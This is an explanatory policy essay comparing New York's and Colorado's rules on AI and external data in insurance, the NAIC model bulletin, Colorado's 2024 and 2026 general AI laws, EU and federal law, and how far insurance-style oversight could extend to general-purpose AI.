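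An insurer remains responsible for the data and models it buys, and it cannot rely solely on a vendor's assurance that a product complies with the law. Its contracts should give it the right to audit the vendor or receive independent audit reports, and should require the vendor to cooperate with regulators. These terms apply only "where appropriate and available", which could matter a lot to a small insurer that depends on a large vendor.

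New York gives consumers more specific rights than Colorado's governance rule does. An insurer must tell them whether it uses AI systems or data from outside vendors, and that they can request the specific data behind a decision. According to Alston & Bird's *Privacy, Cyber & Data Strategy Advisory* (2024), the insurer must give this notice before it uses the data or system in its decision. If the insurer refuses someone or charges them more because of external data or AI, it must give specific reasons and name the source of the information. It cannot withhold detail because a vendor's algorithm is proprietary.

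Life insurers must follow a further rule for accelerated underwriting, a faster process that often skips the medical exam. If an applicant does not qualify, the insurer must give the reasons within 15 days, along with a way to check the data for errors. An applicant moved to the slower process because the data wrongly included another person's debts could then find the mistake and dispute it.

### What changed between the proposal and the final letter

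The Department published its proposal on January 17, 2024, and took comments until March 17. The proposal already contained the three steps, and Gaul and Potesky found only minimal changes in the final text.

Insurers gained some clarity on testing. Debevoise & Plimpton had asked how a company could test for effects on groups it collects no data about, and the final letter limited testing to groups that insurers can identify or infer. The Department also confirmed that insurers may set their own thresholds and standards of proof based on the product and how they use the data or AI.

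Commenters had less success in narrowing the letter's scope. Some pointed out that commercial property and group life insurance may not affect consumers directly. The Department agreed that this is sometimes true but gave no general exemption, noting that sole proprietors also buy commercial policies. It also extended the final letter to health maintenance organizations and nonprofit health insurers, clarified that the letter covers AI systems that don't use external data, and added the vendor contract terms, which come from a national model bulletin.

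Insurers also did not get a guarantee of confidentiality. Under New York's Freedom of Information Law, agency records are public unless an exception applies, so an insurer has to request trade secret protection when it submits a document. Colorado's act makes insurers' filings confidential automatically.

### Discretion and fixed thresholds

Colorado's draft testing rule and New York's letter give different answers to the question of who decides that a gap is too large:

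| | Colorado's draft testing rule (not adopted) | New York's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the test | The Division, which specifies BIFSG and the regressions | The insurer, which chooses methods, measures and thresholds |
| What triggers further work | A significant gap of at least 5 percentage points in approvals or 5% in premiums | A prima facie showing, with no set size |
| What counts as a defense | External variables whose coefficients stay the same after the insurer adds estimated race | A legitimate explanation and a search that finds no less discriminatory alternative |

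New York has the better defense, because an insurer can justify a gap with claims data, which Colorado's draft does not use.

Colorado has the better trigger, despite the problems with sample size. Under a common threshold, two insurers with the same data get the same result, and the regulator can compare companies. In New York, one insurer could search for alternatives while another with identical results stops at step 1. The Department could fix this by publishing a minimum threshold for one or two measures and leaving the later steps unchanged.

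Discretion made the letter easier to finish. New York went from proposal to final text in less than six months, while Colorado's draft was still unadopted in June 2026, almost three years after its release. But New York avoided the question that has delayed Colorado, which is how large a disparity an insurer may have before it must act.

### Developments since 2024

The letter has no effective date. Alston & Bird reported in August 2024 that the Department's staff had given no deadline for compliance and no start date for examinations. Because the letter interprets existing law, the Department could presumably apply that law immediately.

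The Department has since begun to examine AI agents, a newer kind of AI. Around the start of December 2026, it asked financial firms for information about agents that deal with consumers, including those that automate insurance functions (Insurance Journal, *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used*, 2026). It plans to use the answers in future policy.

The legislature has regulated car insurance more directly. In May 2026 it barred insurers from using occupation, education, homeownership or ZIP code to set rates, according to Streetsblog NYC's *State Pols Pass The Non-Controversial Part Of Hochul's Car Insurance Reforms* (2026). Big I New York's *Auto Insurance Fraud and Litigation Reforms Included in Final State Budget* describes a narrower rule that, with some exceptions, stops insurers from using these factors as the "primary basis" for rates. If that is right, an insurer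 might still use ZIP code as one factor among many.

A ban on particular variables is easier to enforce than the letter's assessment, because nobody has to estimate race or decide how large a gap is acceptable. But an insurer can replace a banned variable with a correlated one. Credit scores, for example, are not among the four factors, so insurers that use them still need the letter's three-step assessment.

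The Department also has a new opportunity to ask about such models. Since November 27, 2026, car insurers have needed its approval before any rate increase (Simpson, 2026, *New York Finalizes Rule Requiring Prior Approval of Auto Rate Increases*). Previously, they could raise average rates twice within 12 months without approval if the total increase stayed below 5%.

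## What later AI laws took from the insurance rules

New York took the vendor contract terms in its final letter, including the phrase "where appropriate and available", from a model bulletin that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted on December 4, 2023 (NAIC, 2023). The association cannot make law, but state regulators use it to draft texts that each state may then adopt.

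AI rules rarely borrow this clearly from the insurance rules. Others resemble Colorado's or New York's without citing them, but the resemblance is weak evidence of influence because the regulatory tools they share are older than both. American bank regulators, for example, have asked for model inventories since 2011.

### The national model bulletin

Under the bulletin, every insurer should have a written program for AI systems that make or support regulated decisions. The program should cover each system from design to retirement and include inventories of predictive models, checks for drift, a process for vetting vendors and a way to tell consumers that AI is in use. Senior managers who answer to the board are responsible for the program, and the regulator may ask for the documents in an investigation.

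The bulletin is weaker on discrimination than either state's approach. It only "encourages" insurers to test for bias, and it lets them show compliance with the law by other means. It defines an "adverse consumer outcome" as a decision that harms a consumer in a way that violates existing standards, so a large racial gap in approvals counts only if it is already illegal. The bulletin has no equivalent of New York's three steps for determining whether it is. Trade groups objected to the word "bias", which they considered different from the industry's legal standard, but it stayed in the text, according to ProgramBusiness' *NAIC Executive Committee Adopts AI Bulletin Leaving ‘Bias’ in Text* (2023).

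Its scope is wider, though, because it covers claims and fraud detection, which New York's letter leaves out, and isn't limited to the three lines of insurance in Colorado's governance rule. Unlike that rule, it does not require an annual report or an attestation.

Colorado probably had some influence on the bulletin, though this is not documented. The state's governance rule took effect three weeks earlier, and its insurance commissioner, Conway, was a co-vice chair of the responsible committee, according to an announcement reproduced by Monitaur, a company that sells AI governance software. But the bulletin bases its expectations on the NAIC's own model laws and its 2020 principles for AI.

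By early 2026, 23 states and Washington, D.C., had adopted the bulletin (Mills, 2026, *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026*), making it the closest thing to a national standard. Twelve states have piloted a common tool for examining how insurers govern AI. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the association is extending the pilot to machine learning. The tool could matter more than the bulletin because it gives examiners in different states the same questions to ask.

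States can also add to the bulletin. When Connecticut adopted it in February 2024, the state added an annual certification that the national text lacks (Day Pitney, *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin*, 2024). In December 2026, Connecticut proposed also requiring insurers to keep testing the AI they use in underwriting and claims and to have mechanisms to halt unauthorized AI actions, according to Rodriguez's *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (2026).

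The proposal's effect depends on what insurers must test for. Testing whether a model is still accurate would add little, since the bulletin already lists model drift among the things to check. Testing for racial gaps would raise the questions that have held up Colorado's draft testing rule since 2023.

### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado extended AI regulation beyond insurance with Senate Bill 24-205, which the governor signed on May 17, 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems, which make, or are a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans.

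The act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavors people because of a protected trait. Its list of traits was longer than the 2021 insurance act's and included age, genetic information, limited English proficiency and veteran status. Adding age to the insurance act would be awkward because life insurers price by it. The definition excluded a company's use of a system solely to test itself for discrimination.

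This definition relied on the word "unlawful", so other laws determined which disparities counted. The insurance definition instead compares outcomes with losses and costs. The legislature did not reuse that test, possibly because an employer has no equivalent of a claims record against which to compare a gap in hiring.

The act's duties look more like those in the insurance rules. *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) required developers and deployers (the companies that use a system) to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. The law presumed that a deployer had done so if it ran a risk management program, completed an impact assessment, reviewed each system every year and gave consumers certain rights. The program and yearly review resemble the governance rule, but that rule has no counterpart to the act's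 appeal to a human reviewer.

The documented link between the 2021 and 2024 acts is an exemption. An insurer subject to the 2021 act and the commissioner's rules counted as being in "full compliance" with the 2024 act. The same applied to developers of AI systems used by insurers. The legislature thus treated the insurance rules as an adequate substitute for its general law, even though they gave a rejected life insurance applicant no right to human review, which the general law gave a rejected tenant.

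### The 2026 replacement

The 2024 act's duties were due to begin on February 1, 2026, but legislators postponed them to June 30 in response to business concerns about readiness (Werner, *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law*, 2024, later updated). On April 27, 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while a lawsuit was pending (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The governor signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 14 (Mayer Brown, *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

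The replacement does not take effect until January 1, 2027, so the old duties seem to have formally begun in June. Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed he would not enforce them over the summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* keeps most of the consumer rights and drops the duties aimed at preventing discrimination:

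| Deployer's duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk management program and impact assessment | Yes | No |
| Yearly review for discrimination | Yes | No |
| Report to the attorney general on finding discrimination | Within 90 days | No |
| Notice that the company uses such a system | Yes | Yes, and a prominent public notice is enough |
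| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review of an adverse decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

After an adverse decision, a deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's role in it. Developers must describe their systems' intended uses, training data and known limitations to deployers. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 the office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

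PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the change as a shift toward the real-world outcomes of AI. The new law is broader in one respect, because it applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision, even if a person makes the final choice. But the outcomes it covers are individual refusals and worse terms. The law does not require companies to compare results across groups, so a lender could send every rejected applicant a correct notice without learning that its model rejects Black applicants twice as often. The applicants could still sue under existing discrimination law, which the act leaves in place, but each would see only their own notice.

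The 2026 act keeps the exemption for insurers. An insurer "subject to the requirements" of the 2021 act is treated as complying with the 2026 act in its insurance business, but not in its hiring. The new text no longer mentions developers of insurers' AI systems, so an outside vendor that sells an underwriting model now seems to owe the insurer the same documentation as any other developer.

The exemption also leaves a gap. A home insurer is probably "subject to" the 2021 act, because its general ban applies to home insurers, but the governance rule does not cover home insurance. The insurer would then not have to provide the 2026 act's notices or a model inventory. The legislature seems to have seen part of this problem, since it gave the insurance commissioner new power to write rules on consumer notices. It also passed a separate law for health insurers in 2026, House Bill 26-1139, on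 the use of AI in utilization review.

In 2024, the exemption spared insurers a second set of governance duties. The repeal reversed that effect. From 2027, insurers under the governance rule will have to oversee and inventory their models and look for racial discrimination, but Colorado's general AI law will not require banks, landlords or employers to do so.

### The dispute over the attorney general's rules

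The 2026 act requires the attorney general to adopt rules by January 1, 2027, on notices, data correction and human review. His department published an interim draft on October 6, 2026, and held a public hearing on October 26, when the rules were still unfinished.

Business groups mainly want more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked, for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, that the rules apply no earlier than twelve months after final publication. The department had offered only a statement that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objected that such a statement does not bind future enforcement, which is a fair point, especially as Weiser's term ends in January 2027. Technology and banking groups also complained about the timing and conflicts with existing laws, according to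 Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

A second disagreement is over when a system has influenced a decision. The draft presumes that it has if the system's output concerns the person, the decision-maker reviewed that output and the decision matches it. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, because it covers cases where a trained reviewer reached the same conclusion independently. But a company can rebut the presumption by showing that its reviewer independently examined substantial information. The burden seems to belong with the company because it has that evidence and the consumer doesn't. Without a presumption, a company could have an employee approve each automated recommendation and then call every decision human.

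The draft would also require deployers to name the sources of the personal data they used, including data brokers. The Chamber would prefer categories, such as "public records", and argues that tracing every source is infeasible for companies with many vendors. That objection is somewhat persuasive for data that passes through several brokers. The legal argument for categories is weaker, because the act lists "types, categories, and sources" separately, and no one could tell from a category alone where to correct an error. New York already expects insurers to name the source of information behind an adverse decision.

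Consumer and privacy groups think the draft rules are too lenient. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Consumer Federation of America, and the children's advocacy group Fairplay filed joint comments that called the rules a positive step but objected to provisions that deployers could use to evade responsibility. The act itself leaves some room for this, since it requires human review only where it is "commercially reasonable" and lets companies withhold trade secrets.

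This argument matters to insurers even though they are exempt, because the attorney general's rules would be an obvious model for the commissioner if he uses his new power over notices.

### European and federal law

The European Union's AI Act lists AI systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, document the system and allow for human oversight. These duties resemble the governance rules in Colorado and New York, but the act does not refer to either state. Its high-risk list leaves out car insurance, which Colorado has covered since 2025. The act lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, under strict conditions when they need it to detect and correct bias, whereas Colorado's draft testing rule would have insurers estimate race.

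The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. The EU has since delayed them, and Monitaur describes a 16-month "runway" for insurers, which would put the start in December 2027.

The U.S. federal government has tried to discourage state AI laws. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that are more than "minimally burdensome" and threatened to restrict some federal grants. The administration also urged Congress to override state laws that conflict with its policy. In *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations*, Levy (2026) reported in June that the White House had given no sign of suing a state under the order or withholding money. Congress had not passed an override by early December.

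An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and state insurance laws have extra protection. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute does not override a state law regulating the business of insurance unless the federal statute specifically relates to insurance. A general federal ban on state AI laws would therefore probably leave Colorado's 2021 act and New York's discrimination statutes in force, unless Congress named insurance or clearly set the 1945 act aside. The ban would be far more likely to override Colorado's 2026 act, because most of that act does not regulate insurance.

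### Applying the insurance tools to general-purpose AI

Insurance is unusually well suited to such rules. The state licenses and examines each insurer, every application ends in a recorded decision, and regulators have long compared prices with expected losses. Most of these conditions are absent for developers of general-purpose models and of frontier models, the most capable ones.

Model inventories would carry over fairly well to AI developers. A developer can keep a list of its models and versions without holding a license, and Colorado's 2026 act already requires developers of covered systems to keep version identifiers and changelogs for three years. Recording what each model is for would be harder. An insurer knows that a model sets car premiums, but a chatbot's developer cannot list everything its users do with it.

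The 2026 act avoids this problem by excluding a chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and a usage policy forbids using it for them. A landlord who ranks rental applicants with such a chatbot anyway is probably a deployer, but that use would appear only in the landlord's records.

Attestations need someone to check them. A state could punish a false attestation by an unlicensed company as a deceptive trade practice, as the 2026 act does with violations of its own duties, but finding false attestations is harder. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 and the equivalent of 0.4 full-time staff to carry out the act, which covers employers, lenders, landlords and schools. O'Shaughnessy doubted that even Colorado's much larger insurance division could judge insurers' algorithms. Outside auditors could do some of the checking for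 the few frontier developers, but they would need an agreed standard to audit against.

Holding the deploying company responsible for its vendors works in insurance because an insurer is usually large enough to investigate what it buys. A small employer that rents a hiring tool built on another company's general-purpose model can't do that, and it has little power to demand audit rights. The 2026 act instead has courts divide fault between developer and deployer in discrimination suits, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discriminatory acts to the other. This works without a supervising regulator, but only if a victim suspects discrimination and can afford to sue. It also requires a deployer, and there may be none if a person downloads a model and misuses it at home.

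Outcome tests could work wherever an AI system makes many similar decisions. They may suit lending even better than insurance, because federal law already requires many mortgage lenders to collect applicants' race, and repayment provides a measure of risk. Hiring is harder to test, since an employer never sees how the people it rejected would have performed. A general-purpose chatbot has no approval rate. A tester could send it identical questions under different names and compare the answers, but would have to decide which differences matter without anything like claims data to show which ones do.

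The insurance tests are of little use for the most serious risks of frontier AI, such as help with a cyberattack, because they compare averages over many past decisions, and a single cyberattack could be a disaster. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 300,000 failures in a billion similar requests. Someone trying to cause harm would also search for requests that make the model fail. Developers therefore have to look for dangerous abilities before release and limit what a system can do afterward. The EU's AI Act has separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, including adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents.

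Connecticut's proposed requirement to halt unauthorized AI actions is closer to those duties than anything in Colorado's or New York's insurance rules. A company could test a mechanism for halting those actions without estimating anyone's race or waiting years for claims.
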